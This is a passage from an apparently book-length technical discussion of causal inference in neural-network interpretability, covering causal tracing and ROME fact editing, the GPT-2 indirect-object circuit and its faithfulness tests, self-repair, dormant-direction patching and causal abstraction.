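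total effect = E[ Y_x ] − E[ Y_x* ]

natural direct effect = E[ Y_{x, Z_x*} ] − E[ Y_x* ]

natural indirect effect = E[ Y_{x*, Z_x} ] − E[ Y_x* ]

Z_x is the amount of aspirin a patient would take on the drug. For the indirect effect, we withhold the drug but give each patient that amount of aspirin. For the direct effect, we give the drug but keep the aspirin at the amount the patient would take without the drug.

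The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems, but not in general. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when taking the drug, and recovers only if both are taken. The drug cures this patient, yet the direct and indirect effects are both zero, because neither the drug nor the aspirin works alone.

These are third-rung quantities, so a trial on patients generally cannot measure them directly, but we can run a neural network on the same input as often as we like. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed this out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, which introduced mediation analysis to the study of language models. In one example, given "The nurse said that", the model assigns "she" a probability of 22.4 per cent and "he" 3.1 per cent. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes these figures to 2.4 and 31.5 per cent. To measure how much of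 this change passes through a neuron, they leave "nurse" in the sentence and set the neuron to the value it has for "man". The approach is now so widespread that Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) use it to organise a survey of the whole field, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*.

### Three runs of one prompt

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied mediation analysis to facts. The models they studied split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and compute a list of numbers for each token at each layer, called its hidden state. A layer computes a new hidden state by adding two things to the old one:

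h_new = h_old + a + m

The attention part, a, brings in information from earlier tokens. The other part, m, comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one token at a time.

Causal tracing, their version of activation patching, runs the model three times. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt and the researchers save all its activations. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer identify it. The third run uses the same corrupted subject, but the researchers restore the activation from the clean run at one token and layer, then let the rest of the computation continue as usual. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

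| Run | Probability of "Seattle" |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 |
| Corrupted | 0.05 |
| Corrupted, with a middle-layer state restored at the subject's last token | 0.60 |
| Corrupted, with a middle-layer state restored at "in" | 0.06 |

The total effect of the corruption is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. The indirect effect of the state at the subject's last token is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, or 65 per cent of the total, while the state at "in" has an indirect effect of 0.01. These are natural indirect effects in Pearl's sense, where x* is the corrupted subject, x is the clean subject and Z_x is the restored activation.

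The indirect effects of different states can add up to more than the total effect, unlike Shapley values, which divide the total among the states. Each layer builds on the hidden state it receives, so the state one layer later might also have an indirect effect of 0.55, and the two would sum to more than the total of 0.85. A large indirect effect means that the state contains enough information about the answer for the model to use, but that information may have entered at any earlier layer.

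### From tracing to storage

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completed correctly. The average probability of the correct answer was 27.0 per cent in the clean run and 8.5 per cent in the corrupted run. Restoring a single hidden state at the subject's last token raised this average by up to 8.7 percentage points, with the peak at layer 15. Restoring MLP outputs at that token raised it by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. For the last two figures, they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single MLP or attention output generally had a negligible effect.

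In a further test, they restored an early hidden state while freezing the later MLP outputs for that token at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, while freezing attention instead made no similar difference. So the information about the subject has to pass through the middle MLPs before it helps the model answer. The usual pattern had exceptions. For the location of "Mitsubishi Electric", for example, the activations at "Mitsubishi" mattered and those at "Electric" did not.

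From these results they hypothesised that the middle MLPs recognise a subject and output facts about it, and that attention in later layers copies those facts to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

Tracing changes activations, but a model's lasting knowledge is in its weights. Meng and colleagues therefore built an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), to test whether they could write a new fact into the weights of one MLP. They treat a weight matrix W in the MLP as a memory that turns a key k, representing the subject, into a value v, representing what the model knows about it, so that Wk = v. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they take the key k* from the subject's last token and search for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris". They then change the matrix to

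W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys are common, and including it keeps changes to other memories small. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix, a key at right angles to k* gives the same value as before.

They edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, the centre of the MLP effect in the traces, and tested 7,500 false facts. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 100.0 per cent of cases with the original wording and 96.4 per cent with a paraphrase. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before the edit. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome also described it as across from St Peter's Basilica. When they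 tried other layers and tokens, edits generalised best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, as the traces had suggested. They took this as confirmation that facts are "indeed stored" in these MLPs.

### Testing the link fact by fact

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether tracing an individual fact shows where to edit it. They tested GPT-J, which has 28 layers, on 652 facts that it completed correctly. Editing methods usually change layers 4 to 9, but many of these facts had their largest tracing effects in other layers, such as 16 to 20.

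For each fact, they measured the tracing effect of the MLPs at a range of layers, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. They then used ROME to replace the fact at each of those layers in turn, and gave every edit a rewrite score:

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7 / 0.8, or about 0.88.

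If a fact is easiest to change where it is stored, and tracing finds that place, then edits should score higher at layers with larger tracing effects. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues could predict 94.7 per cent of the variation in rewrite scores from the choice of layer alone, 1.6 per cent from the tracing effect alone, and 94.8 per cent from the two together.

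ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, layer 28, so most of the 94.7 per cent must come from the failure of edits there. Nearly all other edits succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But the result is similar on a harder test, which measures whether the edit also works on paraphrases. On that test, the layer accounted for 27.9 per cent of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 30.3 per cent.

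Tracing may be a better guide to other kinds of edit. Hase and colleagues tried five editing goals with four methods: ROME; its successor MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers; ordinary training limited to small changes in one layer; and the same training in five layers. The table shows the percentage of variation in rewrite scores that they could predict for two of these methods.

| Goal of the edit | ROME: layer alone | ROME: layer and tracing | Training five layers: layer alone | Training five layers: layer and tracing |
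|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | 94.7 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| Produce the answer from the corrupted run | 29.4 | 31.0 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| Erase the true answer | 85.7 | 85.8 | 69.8 | 70.0 |
| Strengthen the true answer | 88.0 | 88.0 | 42.4 | 43.6 |
| Force the true answer when the subject is corrupted | 42.2 | 42.5 | 63.4 | 66.6 |

The largest gain from tracing was 3.2 points, in the bottom row. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, and when facts were located by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them. In a separate analysis, tracing was no more useful for 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where a single location seems most plausible.

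### Two estimands

Tracing and editing are both interventions, but they measure different things. Write s for the subject, r for the rest of the prompt, o for the true answer and o′ for the new one. The two estimands are the averages, over facts, of

tracing: P( o | corrupted s, r, do(h = h_clean) ) − P( o | corrupted s, r )

editing: P( o′ | s, r, do(W = W′) ) − P( o′ | s, r )

| | Causal tracing | Editing |
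|---|---|---|
| Subject in the prompt | corrupted | intact |
| What the researcher changes | activations, in one run | weights, for all later runs |
| Where the new value comes from | the model's own clean run | a search for whatever produces the new answer |
| Outcome | return of the old answer | appearance of the new answer |

In the structural causal model of the network, causal tracing replaces the equation for an activation with a constant, while model editing replaces the equation with a different one, which the network will apply to every input.

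Editing can work equally well at layers that causal tracing does not identify. Suppose a network has three layers, each of which adds a number to a running total. It answers "Seattle" if the total is positive and "Paris" if it is negative. For the Space Needle, layer 2 adds 5 and the others add nothing. When the subject is corrupted, no layer adds anything. Restoring layer 2's output brings the total back to 5, while restoring the output of layer 1 or 3 has no effect, so tracing correctly identifies layer 2 as the one that supplies the answer. But editing any of the three layers to add an extra −10 whenever the subject is the Space Needle changes the answer to "Paris".

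Real models also add up contributions from their layers, and Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the model has accumulated over five or ten others. The example may also explain why tracing did best when the goal was to force the true answer with a corrupted subject. That task has the same prompt and outcome as tracing, although it still changes weights and searches for their new values.

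### Whether "stored" is the right word

Hase and colleagues distinguish the question causal tracing answers, which is where a model carries information during a run, from the question of where to intervene to change the model's output. They do not conclude that the method is invalid, and they credit it with revealing the importance of the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

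More recent evidence supports this defence. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words over several steps instead of generating text from left to right. They located facts in two such models, LLaDA and Dream, by tracing, by setting MLP outputs to zero, and by using gradients to estimate the effect of small changes. The other two methods ranked the layers in nearly the same order as tracing, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. Tracing therefore seems to measure something real about how these models recall facts.

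The word "stored" causes the trouble. Hase and colleagues use it too, which makes their result sound stranger than it is. They write that they can change a fact by editing weights somewhere other than where methods such as tracing suggest it is stored. If we say only that restoring the MLP outputs around layer 17 brings back the right answer after the subject has been corrupted, we have no reason to expect an edit at layer 6 to fail. This narrower statement also leaves open whether restoring other activations would work just as well. The conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact was already consistent with successful edits at many layers, but it fits poorly with the idea that tracing finds where a particular fact is.

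Meng and colleagues also argued for storage on the grounds that their edits worked. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this kind of argument by searching for the best edit to a model's internal representations at a given place. In their example, the best edits at randomly chosen places could change the model's behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited place encodes the behaviour. Comparing edits across places, as Meng and colleagues did, is more informative than a single success, but the place that works best may depend on the editing method. In GPT-2 XL, for instance, Meng and colleagues found that ordinary training of a single layer worked best at layer 1 or layer 0, depending on the version, rather than at layer 18.

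### Localisation and editing since 2025

Park and Jo also compared tracing results with the success of edits at different layers. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits remained effective beyond the layers identified by tracing. The LLaDA result does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares averages over many facts. Layers that matter for recall on average can also be good places to edit on average, even if tracing one fact reveals nothing about where best to edit it. Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by measuring the success of edits directly.

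A good location didn't guarantee a successful edit. When the new answer was a single token, edits worked about as well in the diffusion models as in ordinary ones. With longer answers, edits failed much more often because the search for new values had left out the half-finished answers that diffusion models produce along the way. Including them in the search recovered much of the loss without changing the location.

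In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) give a few hand-picked examples that raise doubts about whether a fact has a single location. In GPT-2 XL, they traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. They also edited Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany and read off the top-ranked words from each layer's hidden state. Before the edit, words related to South Africa first appeared among the top ten at layer 39. After the edit, "Germany" was already the top word at layer 24, so the model seems to have reached the new answer by a different route. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) also argues against a single location.

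Some papers still use the language of storage. *LyapLock* (2025) describes the middle MLPs as the "primary storage area for factual knowledge". *Moir* (2026) runs causal tracing on six models, edits the six neighbouring layers with the largest combined effect in each, and says some of the results suggest "highly localized factual storage". *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that formulas and descriptions of a rule trace to early layers and worked instances to middle ones. It calls these "storage patterns" and edits different layers accordingly.

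Tracing may still be a reasonable way to narrow down the candidate layers, provided that researchers then try the edits. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) traced facts in Google's Gemma-2-2B and settled on layers 3 to 10, but also made the same 1,000 edits in each of eight candidate ranges of layers. Only the trial edits directly measure how well editing works in each range.

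## "The circuit" for a sentence-completion task: sufficiency, necessity and uniqueness

A fact may have no single location in a model, but a skill might still depend on a small set of components. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object of "gave", so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They found a circuit of 26 components that accounts for most of the model's performance on this task, and other researchers now call it "the IOI circuit". Calling it "the" circuit suggests that these components are enough for the task, that the model needs them, and that no others would do. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

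### Twenty-six attention heads

The components are attention heads. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens and copies information from them in proportion to those weights.

Before a language model outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Wang and colleagues measured performance by subtracting the logit of the wrong name, John, from that of the right one, Mary. The average difference was 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, which they built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of sentences. The task remains a common test case, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a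 lower accuracy of 79.7 per cent, presumably because it counts an answer as right only if the name beats every other token.

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They replaced what one head sends directly to the output with what it sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names, and kept the other heads fixed. Three heads whose replacement caused a large drop became the first group. They then looked for heads that influence those three, and so on back towards the input.

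| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | copy information about each token to the next one |
| Duplicate token | 3 | detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | do the same by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | reduce the weight that the name movers give to the repeated name |
| Name mover | 3 | copy the remaining name to the output |
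| Negative name mover | 2 | lower the logit of the name they read |
| Backup name mover | 8 | mostly copy names too, but matter mainly when the name movers are knocked out |

Lin and Liu put the number of heads at ten in a later summary, but the original paper lists these 26.

Together the heads find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left over. If this account is right, the model should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. To test this, Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentions Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one about the gift. GPT-2 Small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence repeated John instead. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but the result supports their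 description of what the heads do.

### Three claims about a circuit

Let M be the whole model and C the circuit, and let F(C) be the average logit difference when every head outside C is knocked out. F(M ∖ C) is the same average when the heads in C are knocked out and the rest are left alone. The three claims are then:

C suffices: F(C) ≈ F(M)

C is needed: F(M ∖ C) is far below F(M)

C is the only one: F(C′) ≈ F(M) only for sets C′ that contain C

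The third formula allows for larger sets because adding harmless components to a sufficient circuit, up to and including the whole model, gives another sufficient set. All three claims are about interventions, so they belong on the second rung of Pearl's hierarchy.

Suppose a model has two pathways, A and B, and its output is right if at least one of them works. Each pathway is then sufficient for the right answer, but neither is necessary. A researcher who found only A could show that it does the whole task and call it "the circuit", and another researcher could do the same with B.

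| The output is right if | Proposed circuit | Suffices | Needed | The only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B works | A | yes | no | no |
| A or B works | A and B | yes | yes | no |
| at least two of A, B and D work | A and B | yes | yes | no |
| A and B both work | A and B | yes | yes | yes |

In the third row, A and B together are enough, and removing both breaks the model. But A and D are also enough, so evidence of sufficiency and necessity does not establish uniqueness.

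### How much the circuit reproduces

Wang and colleagues test sufficiency with a measure they call faithfulness, |F(M) − F(C)|, which is the gap between the model's performance and the circuit's. For the circuit of 26 heads, the gap was 0.46, or 13 per cent of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance.

This figure depends on how the heads are knocked out. Setting a head's output to zero gave erratic results, because later components may rely on its average value. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the output with its average over sentences from the same template that contain three different names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps whatever the sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next. They also left all the MLPs in place. When they knocked out every MLP after the first layer, the logit difference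 fell to −1.1, so the model gave the wrong name the higher logit. The 26 heads are therefore nearly sufficient without the other attention heads, but they could not do the task without the MLPs.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit in other ways. The original test knocks out whole heads, although the circuit specifies which heads send information to which others. When Miller and colleagues instead knocked out the connections outside the circuit, treating token positions separately, the median score was well over 100 per cent. They think this test fits the hypothesis best. A score above 100 per cent means the circuit separates the two names more strongly than the full model does. Scores were lower when they used activations from a single three-name sentence instead of an average, and lower again when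 they ignored token positions. Some combinations gave scores below zero.

The circuit's score even depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. If the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.25, or 89 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by dividing first, and they found sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. So the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

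These scores are all correct, but they measure slightly different things. Miller and colleagues explain that setting heads to zero tests whether the circuit can also predict that a name comes next, while using averages tests only whether it can choose between the names. They show the difference with a tiny model that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". Its builders translated a known program directly into weights, so how it works is known. One connection carries only each character's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing its value with the value from another input therefore changes nothing, but setting it to zero destroys information the model depends on. The connection belongs to the circuit only under the second kind of ablation. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to fail on this model, but they recovered the correct circuit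 perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined it using the same kind of ablation as the methods.

"The circuit achieves 87 per cent of the model's performance" is therefore incomplete as a causal claim without a description of what replaced the missing activations, because the replacement is part of the estimand.

### Knocking out what seems important

For necessity, Wang and colleagues used a test called minimality. For each head v in the circuit, they looked for a set K of other heads in the circuit that makes this quantity large:

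| F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K) |

This measures how much difference v makes once the heads in K are removed. For one duplicate token head, K consists of the other two. Removing the head as well lowers the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60, a drop equal to 37 per cent of the full model's score. Every head had an effect of at least 1 per cent for some choice of K.

The test shows that every head in the circuit contributes something to the task. But the researchers ran it with every head outside the circuit already knocked out, so it doesn't show that the intact model needs any of these heads. The most direct evidence counts against that need: when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. They identified the eight heads with the largest effects after the knockout and added them to the circuit as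 "backup name movers".

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They ran it on 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the answer. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

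Wang and colleagues had suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so its backups must have another cause. They speculate that training sometimes breaks components, which would make backups useful, but they did not test this.

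They illustrate self-repair with a component x that normally has the value u, and an output

y = x + f

where f is a backup that equals 0 as long as x = u, and equals u otherwise. In an ordinary run, y = u + 0 = u. If we set x to 0, the backup becomes u and the output is still u. An ablation would therefore suggest that x does nothing, although x supplied the entire output in the ordinary run.

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the original component or the backup is then responsible for the output, and suggest that Halpern's work on actual causation might help. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, which also applied to the loan program that checks income first, the answer is x, because we can hold f at its actual value of 0, and setting x to 0 then changes the output from u to 0. Wang and colleagues' method for finding the name movers similarly freezes the other heads while changing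 one, which is how it could find heads whose removal makes so little difference.

Freezing does not help if both pathways are always active, as in the example with A and B. Only the pair then counts as a cause, as with the applicant's two grounds for refusal, and testing components one at a time will find neither. Aaron Mueller argued in 2024 that this is a general problem for interpretability research, because most of its causal methods are versions of the "but for" test, which misses causes that are each sufficient by themselves. Mueller also argued that one component in a network may affect a second, and the second may affect the output, without the first affecting the output. Testing each link separately is therefore not enough to establish a whole circuit.

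A large drop after an ablation is therefore good evidence that the model, as it stands, needs the component for the task, but a small drop is weak evidence that the component does nothing.

### Other circuits that would do

Wang and colleagues' results are evidence that the 26-head circuit is not unique. They also built a "naive" circuit from just 13 of those heads, leaving out the backup heads, the negative heads and some of the others. Its faithfulness gap was about 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. One likely reason is that it omits the negative name movers, which lower the logit difference. Removing them from the full circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, above that of the whole model. Judged only by how well it reproduces the model's average performance, the smaller circuit would be the better explanation.

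They prefer the larger circuit because of their third test, completeness, which compares the circuit and the model after the same damage. For every set K of heads in the circuit, the quantity

| F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K) |

should be small. A circuit that contains only pathway A fails. When K is A, nothing remains of the circuit, but the model still has B. A circuit that contains both A and B passes, so completeness is a way of finding missing backups.

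There are too many possible sets to try them all, so Wang and colleagues first tried random sets and whole groups, such as the name movers. On these, the 26 heads did well and the naive circuit did worse. They then built sets one head at a time, each time adding the head from a random sample that made the most difference. This produced gaps between C ∖ K and M ∖ K of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's normal score, and both circuits did about equally badly. Heads outside the circuit must be responsible, since they are the only difference between C ∖ K and M ∖ K. The damaging sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not explain why they mattered. They report that the circuit fails their hardest tests.

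Counting every sufficient circuit requires a much smaller network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute the xor of two inputs, as in the coin models. They tried every possible sub-network and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the test data. For each one, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", that fitted the activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per sub-network, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

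The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. The median was 38 for networks with two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 for those with five, and no network had exactly one. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

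Some of the 85 circuits may be others on the list with an unnecessary connection added, so there are probably fewer than 85 rival explanations. The criterion was also lenient, since a circuit only had to give the right output, and a completeness test would probably exclude some of them. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest circuit would resolve this, because it seems arbitrary to dismiss a completely different explanation for having one extra neuron. They also note that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not mind having several explanations. That is reasonable, but that person can't then claim to have found "the" mechanism. Joshi and colleagues likewise say of circuits in language models that an ablation shows an effect on the tested prompts, but "not yet a unique localisation".

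*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that reached contradictory but seemingly credible conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. In 2025 a third paper found that each was partly right, and that nobody could compare them directly because their experimental methods differed. Lan and colleagues use the case to argue for shared standards and continuous public review. It also suggests that a well-supported explanation may look unique only because nobody has yet proposed another.

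### A patch through a dormant direction

Claims about circuits often become more specific, moving from whole components to directions within them. Wang and colleagues found that the output of the S-inhibition heads carries mainly the position of the repeated name, and to a lesser extent the name itself. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked for a direction that represents this position. They used a search method that tries to find the direction whose patching changes the output most in the desired way. Patching along a direction v of length 1 gives the activations

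h_patched = h + (v · h_source − v · h) v

where h_source comes from the other run. Only the part of h along v changes.

They warn that such a patch can succeed along a direction that the model doesn't use. Their example is a network that takes a number x, computes three activations h = (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output always equals the input, x. The first activation varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is called disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is called dormant. Only the third carries the input to the output.

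Suppose activations from a run with x = 5, where h = (5, 0, 5), are patched into a run with x = 1, where h = (1, 0, 1). Patching h₁ alone doesn't change the output, because the output doesn't depend on it. Patching h₂ alone doesn't either, because h₂ is zero in both runs. But patching along the direction halfway between the h₁ and h₂ axes, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), adds (2, 2, 0), which gives h = (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the network's output for x = 5, even though the patch doesn't change h₃.

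On a graph with h₁ on the horizontal axis and h₂ on the vertical, every ordinary run lies on the horizontal axis. The two runs reach different distances along the diagonal only because their h₁ values differ. The patch moves the first run along the diagonal until it reaches as far as the second, which raises h₂ from 0 to 2. The patch therefore uses a difference in h₁, the disconnected direction, to change the output through h₂, the dormant one. Patching h₁ and h₂ together instead moves the first run along the horizontal axis to (5, 0), and the output remains 1. So patching one direction can have a large effect even when patching the whole component has none.

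Something similar happens in GPT-2 Small. Makelov and colleagues examined the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. According to Wang and colleagues, this MLP contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the first two names, trying to make the model prefer the wrong one. If the logit difference falls by more than 100 per cent, the preference has reversed on average.

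| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Sentences where the wrong name won |
|---|---|---|
| whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| best direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| only the part of that direction that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| whole hidden state after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| best direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The MLP has 3,072 internal activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the activation dimensions are disconnected from the output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the direction they had found, most of its effect disappeared, as it would if the remaining part were nearly dormant. They also show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight edit ROME makes. A ROME edit could therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't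 store the fact, which would help explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed in so many layers.

Some of the researchers who developed the search method objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). In the three-activation network, they tested the direction of h₃, which Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine. They removed the disconnected part, leaving only the part that can affect the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so even this direction would count as an illusion by this test.

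The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. If we stretch it to length 1, as the formula for patching requires, the output is 5 and the genuine direction passes. The diagonal direction also passes, because the part of it that can affect the output points the same way. In this network, the test either rejects both directions or accepts both, so Wu and colleagues are right that it can't distinguish them.

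They also reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information. Makelov and colleagues partly concede this for the small network, noting that the diagonal direction becomes the genuine one if we describe the activations using rotated axes. But they point out that in GPT-2 the rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the hidden state that bypasses it. If h₁ and h₂ stand for the MLP and h₃ for the bypass, the test on the MLP alone works properly, because the part of the diagonal that can affect the output is then just h₂, and patching it has no effect. The distinction between a used and a dormant direction therefore makes sense only relative to a division of the network into components, and researchers should state which division they use.

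The two sides agree more about the experiment than the titles of their papers suggest, since neither holds that GPT-2 Small normally carries the position of the name along this direction in the MLP. They disagree about whether the problem lies in the method or in this particular search. Wu and colleagues interpret the 4.2 per cent as a failure to find anything, and say they often see rates around 85 per cent in their own work. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a direction that removes almost half of the logit difference is important even if it rarely changes the answer. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute depends on what an explanation is for, since a direction that lets someone control the output is useful whether or not the model relies on it.

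A successful patch still supports a claim about an intervention, that changing the activations along this direction changes the output by this much. To say that the model uses the direction, researchers also need to know that no dormant pathway produced the effect, an assumption Lin and Liu call "pathway exclusivity". The failure of the whole-layer patch is good evidence that this assumption is false for the MLP. It is more plausible for the direction in the hidden state, because patching the whole state also reverses the model's preference and the name movers read from that state.

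## Stating the causal model first: causal abstraction

Most claims in explanations of AI models need a stated causal model because they are about something other than individual activations. For individual activations, the network is already a causal model, since its equations are in the program and anyone with a copy can change any number it computes. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab raises this as an objection to writing down a separate causal model, on the grounds that deep learning models are closed, deterministic systems and we know the true causal relations between all their components.

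### Counterfactuals that a computer can check

Suppose a language model complied with a harmful request, and a researcher asks whether it would have refused if one activation at layer 15 had been 2 instead of 0.5. The background factors, U, are the prompt and the random seed, a number that determines every random choice the software makes. If the researcher has kept both, the abduction step of Pearl's procedure has nothing left to infer. The action step sets the activation to 2, and the prediction step runs the rest of the network. This gives a single answer as long as the software repeats its arithmetic exactly, whereas the two coin models gave opposite answers to a counterfactual question because U was hidden.

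Ibeling and Icard prove that the second rung determines the third in a fully deterministic model. Each intervention in such a model has only one possible outcome, so the outcomes of different interventions can be paired in only one way. A network with a fixed prompt and seed is deterministic in this sense, which makes it one of the rare exceptions that the causal hierarchy theorem allows. We can establish this by reading the program, without statistical data.

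Joshi and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that counterfactual claims about a model's output "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". If the claim concerns a stated change to the activations on a recorded run, the researcher can make the change and observe the output. They accept this for a single run in their own refusal example. They also ask when activation patching coincides with a counterfactual. It always does for named activations on a recorded run. The researcher does have to say what stays fixed. For example, backup heads may be left free to respond to an ablation or frozen at their original values. These are different counterfactuals, and the researcher can compute both.

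Their doubts make more sense for a question such as "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" No line of the program sets a variable called "recognises harm". Someone has to decide which activations correspond to it and which of their values count as recognising harm, and different decisions may lead to different answers. The same problem arises with the claim that a bank's model refused a loan because it represented the applicant's income as low.

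Most people who want an explanation are asking about variables of this kind. The Stanford AI Lab replies to the objection by arguing that a step-by-step account of the arithmetic, however accurate, doesn't tell anyone whether a model treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy. To answer those questions, we need a simpler model in human terms and a way to test whether it is true of the network.

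### When a simple model is true of a complicated one

Causal abstraction is a theory of when that is so. It has also been used outside AI, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) cites earlier applications to weather patterns and human brains. The paper compares neural networks to the weather and the economy, which also consist of many small variables that interact in complicated ways.

Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, give an example from nutrition. A scientist has data on the carbohydrates C, fat F and protein P in people's meals, measured in grams, and wants to replace all three with one variable, calories:

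Z = 4C + 9F + 4P

Nine grams of carbohydrate and four grams of fat each contain 36 calories. If calories are the right variable for explaining body weight, replacing one with the other must not change anybody's weight. If it does, "set the calories to 36" has no definite effect on weight, and the simpler model that uses only calories is wrong.

The general definition compares two causal models, a detailed one, L, and a simple one, H. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

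τ( Run(L_i) ) = Run( H_ω(i) )

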